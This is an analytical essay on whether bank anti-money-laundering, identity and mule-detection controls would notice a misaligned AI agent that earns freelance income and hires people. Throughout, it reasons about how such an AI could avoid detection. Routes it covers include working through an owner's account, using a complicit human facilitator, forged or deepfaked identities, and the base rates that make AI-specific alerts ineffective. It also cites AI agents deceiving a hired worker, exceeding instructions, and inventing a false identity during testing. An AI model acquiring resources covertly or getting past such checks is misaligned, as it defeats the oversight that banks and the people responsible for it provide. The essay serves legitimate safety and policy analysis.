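# Would Financial Controls Notice an AI That Earns Its Money and Hires People?

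## What banks and payment firms check, and what sets off an alert

Anti-money-laundering (AML) controls are the legal duties of banks and similar firms to detect and report money with a criminal origin or purpose. To fulfill these duties, a bank checks who its customers are, compares their names with government lists and runs software over their payments. Most people encounter these controls only as paperwork or a phone call about an odd transfer.

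Anti-money-laundering (AML) controls have recently come up in debates about artificial intelligence. An AI system might come to pursue goals that its developers and users did not intend. Such a misaligned AI would probably need money to carry out a plan of any size, whether to rent compute (the hardware on which AI systems run) or to pay people for work that software cannot do. Some people expect AML controls to act as a tripwire at that point, revealing a harmful plan while it is still small enough to stop. Others reply that an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, email or a payment card, could earn its money through ordinary work and have accounts that look like anybody else's. Which view is right depends largely on what the controls are for.

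### A system for people with too much cash

Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look legal. Without an earlier crime, which lawyers call the predicate offence, moving money is not laundering, even if the route is strange. Willkie's *What is money laundering?*, a guide by a US law firm, describes three classic stages. In placement, the criminal gets the money into the financial system, for instance by paying drug takings into a bank. In layering, a series of transactions hides where the money came from, perhaps by passing it through several companies and the accounts of money mules, people who receive and pass on money for someone else. In integration, the money returns to the criminal looking like the proceeds of a legitimate deal. The model dates from the mid-1980s, and *Modern Money Laundering*, from ACFCS, an association of financial-crime specialists, reports that launderers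 now often blur or skip the stages. Money stolen online, for example, is already in the financial system, so it needs no placement.

Many of the controls were designed around cash. The US law behind them, the Bank Secrecy Act, dates from 1970. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States*, the law was based on the premise that crimes such as drug trafficking produce enormous amounts of cash, which criminals then have to turn into something more usable and harder to trace. Banks were best placed to see this, so Congress required them to report it. The Commission's staff thought this worked reasonably well for its purpose. Drug dealers had learned that moving large amounts of cash through a US bank was dangerous, and many preferred to smuggle it over the border. The staff thought it worked much less well for spotting small, routine payments like those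 that funded the 2001 attacks.

Congress has added to the act several times. FinCEN (2026), the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which administers the act, describes the changes in a rule it proposed in April. A 1992 law let the Treasury set minimum standards for a firm's AML programme: internal policies, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made these programmes compulsory and introduced customer identity checks. The programme rules now apply to banks, casinos, insurers, stockbrokers, precious-metal dealers and money services businesses, which include many payment firms.

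Rules outside the United States are much the same in outline, because most countries follow standards written by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its recommendations, according to *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Money Laundering Risks in the Banking System* (2023), a book chapter on bank compliance. Banks must identify their customers and verify the information they give, monitor transactions, and report reasonable suspicions to a national financial intelligence agency. Each country sets its own monetary thresholds and exact legal tests.

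### One customer, from application to closed account

When a freelance translator in Ohio applies for a bank account, the bank must first establish who she is and check her details against other sources. This "know your customer" (KYC) duty also requires the bank to get a general idea of where her money comes from and what her transactions will probably look like. If she tells the bank that publishers pay her about $4,000 a month by transfer, that becomes her profile. If she applied in the name of a company, the bank would also have to ask about its beneficial owners, the people who really own or control it.

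The bank must then do sanctions screening, which means checking that she is not on the Treasury's list of people and organisations with whom Americans may not do business. The check compares names, so it can't find anyone the government has not already listed.

After that, the bank watches the account, a process called transaction monitoring. The FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, describes several ways an account can draw attention. A cashier may notice something odd, or the police may ask about the customer. Staff at a small bank may read reports of large cash payments and foreign transfers. Big banks generally use software. Some programs apply fixed rules, which are stricter for riskier groups of customers. Others adapt, comparing each customer with their own history and with similar customers. The manual warns against relying on history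 alone. Its example is a check-cashing business that deposits large sums of cash, when such a business ought to be withdrawing cash to pay the people who bring in checks.

A payment usually sets off an alert when it doesn't fit the customer. The 9/11 Commission's staff gave the example of a large cash deposit, which is normal for Wal-Mart but would look very odd from someone whose only reported income is a Social Security check. The translator would stand out if $60,000 arrived from a stranger and left again the next morning, but not if a publisher sent another $4,000. Each bank sets its own alert thresholds. The staff wrote that because laundering involves large transactions, banks can safely ignore a significant share of the small ones.

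A bank must file a currency transaction report, or cash report, whenever a customer's cash transactions total more than $10,000 in one business day, whether in one transaction or several (IRS, 2026), even if it suspects nothing. For money services businesses in some areas near the southwest border, FinCEN has temporarily lowered the threshold to $1,000. The report covers only physical currency, so the translator's transfers would never trigger one, whatever their size.

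When the software raises an alert, an analyst compares the payment with the customer's file and may contact her to ask what it was for. If the answer does not settle the matter, the bank has to decide whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN. The legal test is in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the government's online text of the regulation. A bank must report a completed or attempted transaction that "involves or aggregates at least $5,000 in funds or other assets" if the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of these things:

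- The transaction involves "funds derived from illegal activities", or its purpose is to hide or disguise such funds as part of a plan to break federal law or avoid a federal reporting requirement.
- Its design is meant to evade the requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act, as when somebody splits up cash deposits to escape the $10,000 report.
- It "has no business or apparent lawful purpose", or does not fit what "the particular customer would normally be expected" to do, and the bank has looked into the facts open to it, including the background and possible purpose, without finding a reasonable explanation.

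Money services businesses are subject to a similar rule with a lower threshold of $2,000. The eCFR text expressly includes transactions that are part of a suspicious pattern.

The third test matters most for an AI with no criminal record and no criminal income, because it doesn't require the bank to identify a predicate offence, or even guess at one. A bank must report any large enough payment it can't make sense of. But the same wording excludes payments that have a reasonable explanation.

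The bank must file its report within 30 days of first detecting the facts, or within 60 if it needs time to identify a suspect. If the matter is urgent, such as laundering still in progress, it must also phone law enforcement immediately. It may not tell the customer that a report exists. But in September 2026 the regulators confirmed in a joint statement that a bank may ask about the source of funds and may tell a customer that a closure relates to suspected fraud, which is more than many banks had thought they could say. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) summarises the statement.

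The reporting rule does not require the bank to freeze the money or close the account. According to the 9/11 Commission's staff, the bank must keep monitoring, should refuse further transactions it finds suspicious, and sometimes ends the relationship. If the bank closes the account, that may be the only part of this process the customer sees.

### Fraud teams look for a victim

Banks also run fraud detection on many of the same payments. AML analysts want to know where money came from and what it is for, while a fraud team wants to know whether the account holder authorised a payment and, if she did, whether somebody deceived her into it. A thief who buys groceries with a stolen card is therefore a problem for the fraud team. A drug dealer who pays his takings into his own account has authorised the payment and deceived nobody about it, so he is a problem for the AML analysts. The two jobs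 overlap because fraud is itself a predicate offence, which means that handling its proceeds can be money laundering.

Fraud victims complain, often quickly, which gives banks a starting point they usually lack with money laundering. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a Rapid Response Program that helps victims of online fraud and their banks recover stolen funds, including money sent abroad. Victims and institutions reported $362.6 million to it that year. Partner agencies froze $182.2 million, about half, and $95.5 million of that went back to victims. The largest share of the frozen money, $91 million, came from business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a supplier or a manager to get a company to send a payment. Freezing half is a good result, but the total includes only fraud that someone noticed and reported in time.

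### Millions of reports, and few good measures

In fiscal 2025, US firms filed 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs), up from 4.3 million SARs in 2022. About 335,000 institutions and other filers report to FinCEN, but ten of them filed roughly 45% of the SARs in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*.

Each of the 4.8 million SARs records a suspicion, not a proven crime, and banks have good reason to file when in doubt. The law protects them from liability for the reports they make, while violations of the act can be expensive. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025 for such violations, including those by TD Bank.

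Most alerts never lead to a report. In systems that work by fixed rules, the share of false alerts is "believed to be above 98 per cent", according to *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Money Laundering Risks in the Banking System*. Taken literally, that means analysts clear at least 49 alerts for every one that holds up. The figure calls for some caution because the chapter takes it from another source and reports it only as a belief. It also applies to older software. In a pilot with machine learning, United Overseas Bank in Singapore cut false alerts by 40%, while true ones rose by 5%. False alerts also include any cases in which an analyst wrongly cleared a real criminal. No rate of this kind covers crimes that raised no alert at all, and the FFIEC tells examiners that a bank cannot, as a practical matter, detect and report every potentially illicit transaction.

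How investigators use the reports is better evidence of whether they work as a tripwire. Of the cases that the IRS's criminal investigators opened in fiscal 2025, 11.7% originated in a Bank Secrecy Act filing, and about nine in ten of those began with a SAR, which is roughly one case in ten overall. Yet 88.6% of the cases had at least one filing connected with the main subject, so investigators seem to turn to the reports mostly after getting a name from another source. The 88.6% may also slightly overstate how often banks noticed the subject first, because a subpoena from investigators ought to make a bank review the account, and that review can lead to a SAR. At the FBI, 38.8% of active investigations into complex financial crime had links to SARs or cash reports, compared with 15.1% of those into international terrorism.

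The system is strong once the authorities have a name. Through FinCEN, they can ask thousands of institutions at once whether a suspect holds an account. In fiscal 2025 they made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses. Banks can also share information, but they mentioned doing so in only about 65,000 of that year's suspicious activity reports, well under 2%. Each bank mostly judges a customer by the activity in its own accounts.

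Nobody can reliably say what percentage of criminal money the controls intercept, because the total laundered is a guess and figures for the amount stopped are incomplete. The United Nations puts the total at 2–5% of world GDP, but it could be much higher. On average over fiscal 2023 to 2025, cases from the IRS's criminal division in which the main subject had a filing led to $799 million in seizures and $454 million in forfeitures, but it is unclear how much of that resulted from the filings. Even the low end of the UN range is more than $2 trillion a year, so it seems likely that most laundered money gets through, though one US agency's seizures can't show how much.

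### The rules in 2026

None of this year's US changes has altered the $10,000 cash report or the $5,000 SAR test for banks. The biggest proposal, FinCEN's April rewrite of the rules for AML programmes, would have firms shift attention from lower-risk to higher-risk customers. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the bureau would generally take enforcement action against a bank with a properly established programme only if the bank had a significant or systemic failure in running it. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. If FinCEN's version becomes final as it stands, it would take effect twelve months later, according to K2 Integrity (2026), a consultancy.

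Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the department was working on threshold increases that would take account of how long a bank has known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

In August FinCEN permanently exempted US companies from reporting their true owners to the government. Banks had hoped to use that ownership database in their own checks (Sanneh, 2026, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*). They still have to ask business customers who owns them, and a November proposal would keep that duty without making banks repeat the exercise (EconoTimes, 2026, *US Treasury proposes changes to customer due diligence rules*). Comments on it close in January 2027. The proposals and the August rule point towards less scrutiny of familiar, low-risk customers and less independent information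 about who is behind a company. That may be a sensible trade-off for catching launderers who move large sums, but it probably makes something small and new harder to notice.

At each step, a bank compares the customer with something it already has: an identity record, a government list, a forecast of her behaviour, or a known pattern of crime. Would those comparisons detect a misaligned AI while its plan was still small enough to stop?

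## The argument that ordinary earnings would raise no alarm

There is a fairly simple argument that financial controls would not notice such an AI. Their comparisons flag activity that doesn't fit, and when clients pay a person every month for work they wanted, the payments fit very well. If an AI agent did the same work for the same clients, the bank would see the same payments.

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) offer a broader version of the tripwire idea, applying to AI a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of coming threats. They list seven signs that humans may be losing control of a system, and write that early detection leaves time to intervene. One sign is "unauthorized resource acquisition", which includes recruiting human helpers. But if a user tells an agent to find freelance work and to hire help where it needs to, the user has authorised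 both the earning and the hiring, so neither would count as "unauthorized". The payments would be identical whether the agent intended to hand over the profits or spend them on a plan of its own.

### The premises and where they come from

At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. In its early stages, a harmful plan needs only modest sums of money.
2. An AI agent can earn such sums by doing work that people will pay for.
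3. Financial controls react to money with a criminal origin, to a doubtful identity, and to payments that are unusual for the customer or match a known criminal pattern.
4. Steady pay for real work shows none of these.
5. So the controls raise no alert while the plan is still small enough to stop.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument. Its parts come from writers who were mostly discussing something else, and some of them support it less than they appear to.

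In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky suggests that a hostile population of AIs could recruit human allies to rent or buy a site where nobody would switch them off. A "relatively modest amount of property" might be enough. Because the site would officially belong to humans, the authorities could find the danger very hard to detect, which is similar to the argument's claim about bank accounts. But "relatively modest" here means modest for a group trying to overpower civilisation. A building with enough servers for a huge population of AIs would cost far more than a freelancer earns. The premise that small means could be enough looks much more plausible for smaller beginnings, such as renting one server or paying somebody to run an errand.

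The idea of an AI that works for money goes back at least to Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They worked at METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and wanted to measure what they called autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has this ability to the extent that it can make money, "for example through freelance work or cybercrime", turn the money into computing power, install itself on new machines, and switch strategies when one fails. The definition groups freelance work with cybercrime because either could pay for servers, but the two are very different to a bank.

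The group built four agents from GPT-4 and an early version of Claude and gave them 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a file system to a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to be the target. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing run that the report describes in detail, the agent researched a different person with the same name. None of the 12 tasks was to earn money. The agents also often failed to create accounts with online services, so the researchers supplied the login details for most tasks. The report shows that researchers were already worried about AI earnings in 2023, but it provides almost no evidence of what an agent can earn now.

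Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, develop the earning premise much further. A self-sovereign agent, in their definition, is an AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources, without needing continued human participation. They describe four levels on the way there. A level 1 agent depends on a human sponsor for its accounts and servers, and the sponsor can stop it by revoking its credentials. At level 2 the agent controls its own funds and covers its own costs:

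expected revenue ≥ model use + outside tools + rented servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

The agent can still lose everything if somebody shuts down the one server or account it relies on. At level 3 it can copy itself to new servers, and it persists if new copies appear faster than anybody can shut them down. At level 4 it also rewrites its own methods when platforms change their rules or a source of income ends.

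The level 2 condition matters most here because it requires only that the agent break even. Qu and colleagues mention a model that runs for about a dollar an hour, or $168 for a full week, and an agent whose 2,000 blog posts earned roughly $200 in about a week. Those are two different systems, and nobody showed that either could keep it up. Qu and colleagues answer the objection that agents will usually cost more than they earn by saying that an agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow line of work, or only some of the time.

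However, their agent avoids banks, and they don't claim that it would slip past a bank's monitoring. They write that agents have no natural-person identity and would therefore face significant challenges in using traditional banks, so their agent holds and spends cryptocurrency instead. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, explain why cryptocurrency is attractive. Ordinary money has to pass through institutions that can identify customers, monitor payments and freeze accounts. Cryptocurrency mostly lacks such a chokepoint, except where people exchange it for ordinary money or goods, and the controls at those points vary in quality. That may well be a serious gap, but it is a different argument from the one about ordinary earnings. An agent that accepted only cryptocurrency would have to turn away every client who pays by card or bank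 transfer, and so lose much of the normal-looking income that was supposed to keep it from raising an alarm.

The argument is stronger on how the controls work. Its premise fits the US reporting rules well, and critics doubt that the system is effective even for its main purpose. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, write that the current regime "seems far from effective", though they grant that its efficacy is hard to measure. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (2025) cites research that found little evidence that laundering has become more costly or difficult, despite massive investment. If people with criminal income to hide often get through, a worker whose payments contain nothing to hide should get through more easily.

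That inference is reasonable for transaction monitoring but much weaker for identity checks, because an AI lacks the face, birth certificate and credit history that a human launderer has. According to *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance*, about two-thirds of the compliance burden is identifying customers and keeping that information current. So banks put most of their effort into the checks where an AI is at its greatest disadvantage.

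Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, probably comes closest to making the complete argument in *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025). He imagines somebody asking an AI agent to design the most appealing shoe. The agent decides to sell its shoes to confirm that people like them. It now needs a company and somewhere to receive the money, so it might impersonate a human or hire a nominee, a person who fronts the company on its behalf. Knobel compares this to the test in which GPT-4 lied to a hired worker to get a CAPTCHA solved. He wants countries to require every company to have at least one verified human who can be held liable.

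The shoe business would sell real shoes to real buyers, and its sales receipts would look like those of any other small shop. Everything suspicious in the story happens when the agent sets up the company and the account. This suggests that monitoring the payments would find nothing, though Knobel doesn't draw that conclusion because he sets the question of bank checks aside.

### It depends whose account it is

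People who discuss AI earnings often confuse three arrangements, and the premise about steady pay is truer of some than of others.

Suppose the translator in Ohio gives an AI agent access to her freelance profile and asks it to take on extra jobs, telling her clients that she uses AI. Her income rises from $4,000 a month to $5,500. Everything the bank believes about her is still true. She exists, the account is hers, and publishers are paying for translations they received. If an analyst calls to ask about the increase, she can give a true explanation, and the bank will have nothing to report.

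The same goes for money the agent spends on people. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that an agent can hire workers through a labour platform such as Fiverr or Upwork only after a user gives it card details or a login. The fee then appears on the user's statement like any other purchase. The worker may not know that the client is an AI or what the task is for. In one of Krook's scenarios, a user asks for something legal, but the agent goes beyond its instructions and commits a crime. Until then, a bank would see a real customer spending her own money on small jobs.

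The argument is strongest here, but it shows only that the bank would notice nothing. The owner can also read her statements. If she saw that the agent was diverting money, she could complain, and the bank's fraud team would then have the victim it needs to start an investigation. This safeguard depends on how closely she looks, and an owner who has also handed her bookkeeping to the agent may not look at all.

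The situation changes if the owner is no longer involved, and Qu and colleagues note that an agent could keep operating after its human operator loses interest or disappears. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security problems with AI agents that buy and sell, observes that customer checks assume a human account holder and asks who the customer is when an agent transacts independently. The answer is obvious for the translator, but if nobody except the agent has touched an account in a year, the bank can learn very little about who is using it from the name on file, even though that name is still accurate.

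Now suppose the agent works under a person's name but isn't openly that person's assistant. The name might belong to a facilitator, who knowingly lends it, or to someone who never agreed. The payments could be just as regular as the translator's. But the controls are also meant to react to a doubtful identity, and here the identity is false in that the named person isn't doing the work. The argument now depends on nobody discovering this, either when the account opens or afterwards. Seven AI models, all since superseded, failed completely on an identity-check test by the UK AI Security Institute, which concluded that they would face significant barriers "without human enablers". A facilitator is such an enabler. With one, the argument regains much of its strength, but it then depends on a person who knows that something is wrong and could tell someone.

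Using money mules, however, would create the sort of pattern that banks built transaction monitoring to find. Suppose the agent's earnings pass through the accounts of several people who have no connection with the work. These people told their banks to expect a salary and some rent, but money arrives from strangers and soon leaves for other strangers. The pattern looks the same whether the money came from drug sales or from honest translation.

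Honestly earned money may not legally count as laundered, because there may be no predicate offence (the crime that produced it). But a US bank doesn't have to settle that question before it reports payments it can't explain.

So the premise about steady pay is false for mules. An AI that used them would turn unremarkable income into something that looks criminal. Banks do miss mule accounts, and an AI might get away with using them, but better monitoring could fix that. It would not flag the translator's account, because nothing in that account is suspicious.

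### Legitimate income and income that only looks legitimate

The translator's extra $1,500 a month is legitimate income. If an agent earned the same amount from the same publisher by impersonating a real translator who knew nothing about the job, the income would only look legitimate. Under US law, it could be the proceeds of fraud, even if the translation was excellent and the publisher was happy with it.

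This follows from a Supreme Court decision of May 2025, which the Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains. A painting company won two government contracts in Philadelphia by saying it would buy its supplies from a certified disadvantaged business, as the rules required, but that business only passed invoices along and added a markup. The state's transport department considered the painting satisfactory, and the company made more than $20 million. The syllabus of the Supreme Court's *Kousisis v. United States* records the defendants' argument that the department had received the full economic benefit of its bargain. The Court unanimously upheld the convictions, holding that obtaining money through a material lie is enough for wire fraud, even if the victim doesn't lose money overall.

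Since fraud is a predicate offence, a fee for good work may have a criminal origin after all.

It's unclear how often this would apply to an AI, for two reasons. The first is that the lie must be "material", and the Court didn't choose between two tests for that: whether a reasonable person would attach importance to the lie, or, more narrowly, whether the lie goes to the essence of the bargain. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Supreme Court rejects injury requirement for mail and wire fraud*, a law firm's note on the case, calls this area of law "deeply unsettled". A court that hired a certified interpreter would surely care that it got an unknown AI instead, but a shop that wanted 50 product descriptions by Friday might not. Justice Gorsuch worried that, on the majority's reasoning, a babysitter who lied about her criminal record to get the job could face federal fraud charges even if she took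 excellent care of the children. The majority relied on the materiality requirement to keep everyday misstatements out of the criminal courts.

The other difficulty is that fraud requires criminal intent, which Krook argues an AI agent cannot have because it is an artificial entity. If the agent told the lie and no human knew about it, it is hard to say who committed the fraud, and without a crime there would be no criminal proceeds. A facilitator who knowingly lent the agent a name could supply the intent, so two identical payments for the same work might differ in law only because of what one person knew.

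None of this helps the bank spot the payment, because the amount, sender and invoice number are the same whether or not the publisher was deceived. The premise that steady pay shows no criminal origin is still right if it means that the bank can't see one. The legal point becomes useful once somebody discovers the lie, because the bank then has a suspected crime to report and prosecutors may have a charge to bring, even though every client was satisfied.

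### Why a special rule would mostly flag other people

A bank could respond by writing a new monitoring rule for AI-run accounts, but probably very few of its many customers would be misaligned AIs. The following numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose that misaligned AIs run 100 of a country's 10 million accounts, and that a monitoring rule flags half of those 100 along with 1% of all other accounts. The rule would produce 50 correct alerts and 99,999 false ones, so about one alert in 2,000 would be correct. If each alert took half an hour to review, analysts would spend around 1,000 hours for each correct alert. Even then, they might not recognise the account as an AI's, because its income would have a plausible explanation.

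By comparison, if 98% of the alerts in banks' older systems were false, one in 50 was correct, which is about forty times the rate for the imaginary rule.

Catching more of the AIs would barely help. A rule that caught all 100 but misfired just as often would still be right only about once in 1,000 alerts. Reducing the misfires would help far more. If the rule misfired on one ordinary account in 10,000 instead of one in 100, it would produce about 1,000 false alerts, and roughly one alert in 21 would be right. To make misfires that rare, the bank would need to find something that misaligned AIs do and ordinary customers almost never do.

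Signs of automation are an obvious thing to check for. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined 303 job posts on RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people, and found that 32.7% came from software rather than from someone filling in a form. Bursts of posts and reused templates helped confirm this. The study also tested seven simple screening rules and found that they could stop the most blatant abuse with a false-positive rate below 2%. That rate is good for a small marketplace, since 2% of 303 posts is about six. Among 10 million bank accounts, it could mean up to 200,000 false alerts.

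Detecting that an AI runs an account also doesn't show that the AI is misaligned. Suppose well-behaved agents run 1% of the 10 million accounts, or 100,000, for their owners. Even a perfect detector of AI-run accounts would then flag 100,100 accounts, of which misaligned AIs run 100. That is about one in 1,000 again, and the share would fall further as more people let agents handle their money.

Coordination could change the result much more. If one AI ran all 100 accounts and the bank could tell that they belonged together, the bank could judge them as a group. The original rule, which wrongly flags 1% of ordinary accounts, would flag about one account in an ordinary group of 100 and about 50 in the AI's group. If false alerts were independent, the bank could sort all 10 million customers into groups of 100, investigate any group with ten or more alerts, and expect to investigate hardly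 any ordinary groups. Real false alerts cluster, for instance when one employer pays all its staff in an unusual way, but the gap between one and 50 is wide enough to allow for a good deal of clustering.

Banks would find it hard to know which accounts belong together. A shared device or a common payee might link them, if the accounts are at the same bank. If a single agent uses a single account, there is no group to find. And if 100 copies of the same misaligned model each worked for a different, unsuspecting owner, their accounts might have only the model in common, and the company running the model could see that link far more easily than any bank.

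## The case that existing controls would catch or slow an AI

Someone who trusts financial controls can accept this arithmetic, because it assumes an AI that already has an account and is earning. They think getting that far is the hard part. An AI has no legal identity, and nearly everyone who handles money asks for one. If it borrows other people's accounts, it has to get past the controls banks built to detect this.

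Tkeshelashvili and colleagues hold a broad version of this view about AI and include resource acquisition among their warning signs. Most of the detail comes from the reasons officials give for checking people. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's June 2026 press release, *FinCEN Asks Financial Institutions to Detect and Report Illicit Activity*, reports from banks have helped agencies "follow the money" and disrupt crime. The same reasoning would apply to an AI, because whatever it is planning, it has to deal at some point with a firm that is legally required to check its customers.

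### Identity checks come before the first payment

Before the translator in Ohio could receive anything, her bank had to collect her name, date of birth, address and taxpayer number, which for most Americans is a Social Security number. A foreign customer can give the number of a passport or another government document instead of a taxpayer number. These rules appear in a joint advisory that FinCEN (2026) issued in June with three other regulators. The bank must also verify the customer's identity "to the extent reasonable and practicable", and FinCEN encourages banks that doubt a Social Security number to compare it with the government's records. That comparison should catch an invented number, but a stolen identity is harder to catch this way because it matches a real record.

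The payment firm that passes on her clients' money usually asks for much the same details, either because the AML rules cover it too or because its banks insist on it. Freelance platforms have more freedom because US law does not generally treat a job marketplace as a financial institution. A platform can largely decide when to ask for a photo ID or a live face check. But it still has to send the money through a payment firm and a bank, so their checks apply.

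So an agent with no human help might face three identity checks before it earned any money, and the argument about ordinary earnings doesn't apply to checks made that early.

The best measurements of how AI systems cope with these controls come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose identity-check test the seven older models failed. AISI's RepliBench is a set of 20 evaluations of the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet, including passing a financial service's identity checks and buying compute from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks results on 11 of the 20, with each model normally attempting each task ten times. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60%.

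The models did best at the early stages, obtaining compute and money. They struggled to install themselves on new machines and to keep their access afterwards. This weakens the case for relying on banks to stop an AI, because bank controls apply at the stages where the models did best.

However, the 60% figure is an average over 11 tasks, not a pass rate for identity checks. Some of the tasks test quite different skills, such as obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A model could fail four of the 11 every time and still score above 60%. The tasks are also simplified, and AISI thought 2025 models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete several steps in a row undetected.

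Those models are now more than a year old, and their 2025 scores probably understate what current models can do, perhaps by a lot. AISI's blog listed no newer self-replication results by late October 2026, but it reported that the length of cyber tasks models could finish alone was doubling every few months. A model might also try a false identity without any prompting. An Anthropic agent did so online during an AISI cyber test, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, though an online persona is much easier to invent than a bank customer.

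Meanwhile, the checks themselves may be getting weaker. In *Algorithms of Evasion*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Arnold (2026) warns that generative AI can produce convincing identity papers and financial records in bulk. He thinks this could overwhelm detection processes that are still largely manual. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) contains a similar warning about deepfakes (AI-made audio and video that imitate real people) in online identity checks. Arnold quotes FinCEN, which saw banks report more suspected deepfakes in 2023 and 2024. This is only partly reassuring, because the reports leave out any deepfakes the banks didn't suspect.

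Arnold writes about sanctions evasion by states such as North Korea and Iran. He relies on interviews, official reports and earlier research, and his forecasts assume that the use of AI keeps growing, so the paper can't show how often a forged document gets past a bank. He also seems undecided about how much evaders will need other people. He writes that they will still require intermediaries and that AI will mainly let them work faster and on a larger scale, especially in the short term. Yet he also expects networks of AI agents to manage complex schemes without direct human intervention, which would make it increasingly useless to go after the humans involved. Both predictions could come true, one after the other. While evaders still need intermediaries, controls can be applied to those people, since they have real names and a bank can question them.

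He sensibly wants financial firms to prepare their identity checks for deepfakes, but he also wants them to rely more on analysing customers' behaviour, which weakens the tripwire view. Analysing behaviour may work well against sanctions evaders. But an AI that earns a monthly fee for translations behaves like a good customer, so banks that come to trust documents less and behaviour more will be relying on the evidence in which it looks most normal.

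A rough calculation shows how much protection several imperfect checks can give. Imagine that an agent has to pass three of them, at a platform, a payment firm and a bank, and that it starts again under a new identity whenever it fails one. After each failed round there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody investigates and works out what is applying. If s is the chance of passing all three checks in one round and q is the chance of an investigation after a failed round, then the chance of getting in before anybody investigates is

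s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × q)

With q at one in ten, this gives:

| Chance of passing each check | Chance of passing all three in one round | Chance of getting in before an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 59% |
| 90% | 73% | 96% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the protection from these checks can weaken as an agent gets better at passing them. The checks work very well against a clumsy agent, which fails so often that somebody eventually investigates. Against an agent that passes half the time, each check is no better than a coin toss. The formula also overstates the protection because it assumes that the checks are independent, when a forgery that fools one firm will often fool the next.

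One in ten is probably too high as well. A bank that turns down a doubtful applicant may well file a report, but a forged application need not reveal that an AI sent it. UK firms recorded nearly 130,000 cases of identity fraud in the first half of 2026, or roughly 700 a day, according to Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026). With so many cases, the bank would most likely attribute an AI's attempt to a human fraudster.

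A false identity that one bank has recorded may still fail at the next, because nearly 800 member organisations share data on fraud through Cifas, a not-for-profit service. The AI would then lose time and an identity, even if nobody realised that an AI had applied. The checks seem more likely to slow a capable AI than to expose it.

None of this touches an agent that works through the translator's own account with her permission, because she passed the checks herself.

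### Banks do look for mules

An agent that can't open an account might get other people to receive its money. If those people are money mules, the payments may not escape screening, because banks and police work hard to find mules.

In the UK, Cifas members recorded over 22,000 mule cases in 2025, according to Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026). They recorded more than 13,000 in the first half of 2026, 69% more than in the same months of 2025. Of the 2026 cases, 57% involved people under 30 and 17% involved people under 21.

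Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* attributes part of the 69% rise in muling cases to better detection and a new filing category introduced in 2025, so muling itself may not be booming. The totals seem to support this. A 69% rise to about 13,000 cases implies roughly 7,700 in the first half of 2025, which leaves about 14,000 for the second half if Cifas counted the same way throughout. On those figures, the jump came during 2025 and the number has since fallen slightly.

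Police forces also run joint operations, such as the European Money Mule Action. Its 2023 round involved 26 countries and more than 2,800 banks and other financial institutions, with support from Europol, the EU's police agency. Investigators identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters and arrested 1,013 people, according to the European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*. The Spanish Banking Association's *More than 2,800 banks and financial institutions take part* (2023) adds that the operation led to 4,659 investigations and helped prevent an estimated €32 million in losses.

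These figures suggest that an AI would take a serious risk by relying on mules, although they count people and cases and don't show how many accounts the banks closed or how many mules they missed. Even recruiting mules could attract attention. Cifas lists job scams and "business opportunities" among the usual lures, so an AI that advertised for people to receive payments would be using an approach that fraud investigators already know.

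The difficulty is that a bank may look at a mule's account because a fraud victim has complained. *Following the Fraud*, another RUSI paper, deals with authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks somebody into sending money to what looks like a genuine payee. The money often goes to a mule, so when the victim complains, the bank knows which account to check.

If the money came from satisfied translation clients, nobody would complain. The bank would have to notice the mule from the pattern of payments alone, without the complaint that helps it in many fraud cases. The UK and European figures probably show how well banks find mules who handle stolen money, and banks may not be as successful at finding mules who handle honest earnings. They would still find some, particularly if the same people also carried money for ordinary criminals.

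### Wages get some scrutiny as well

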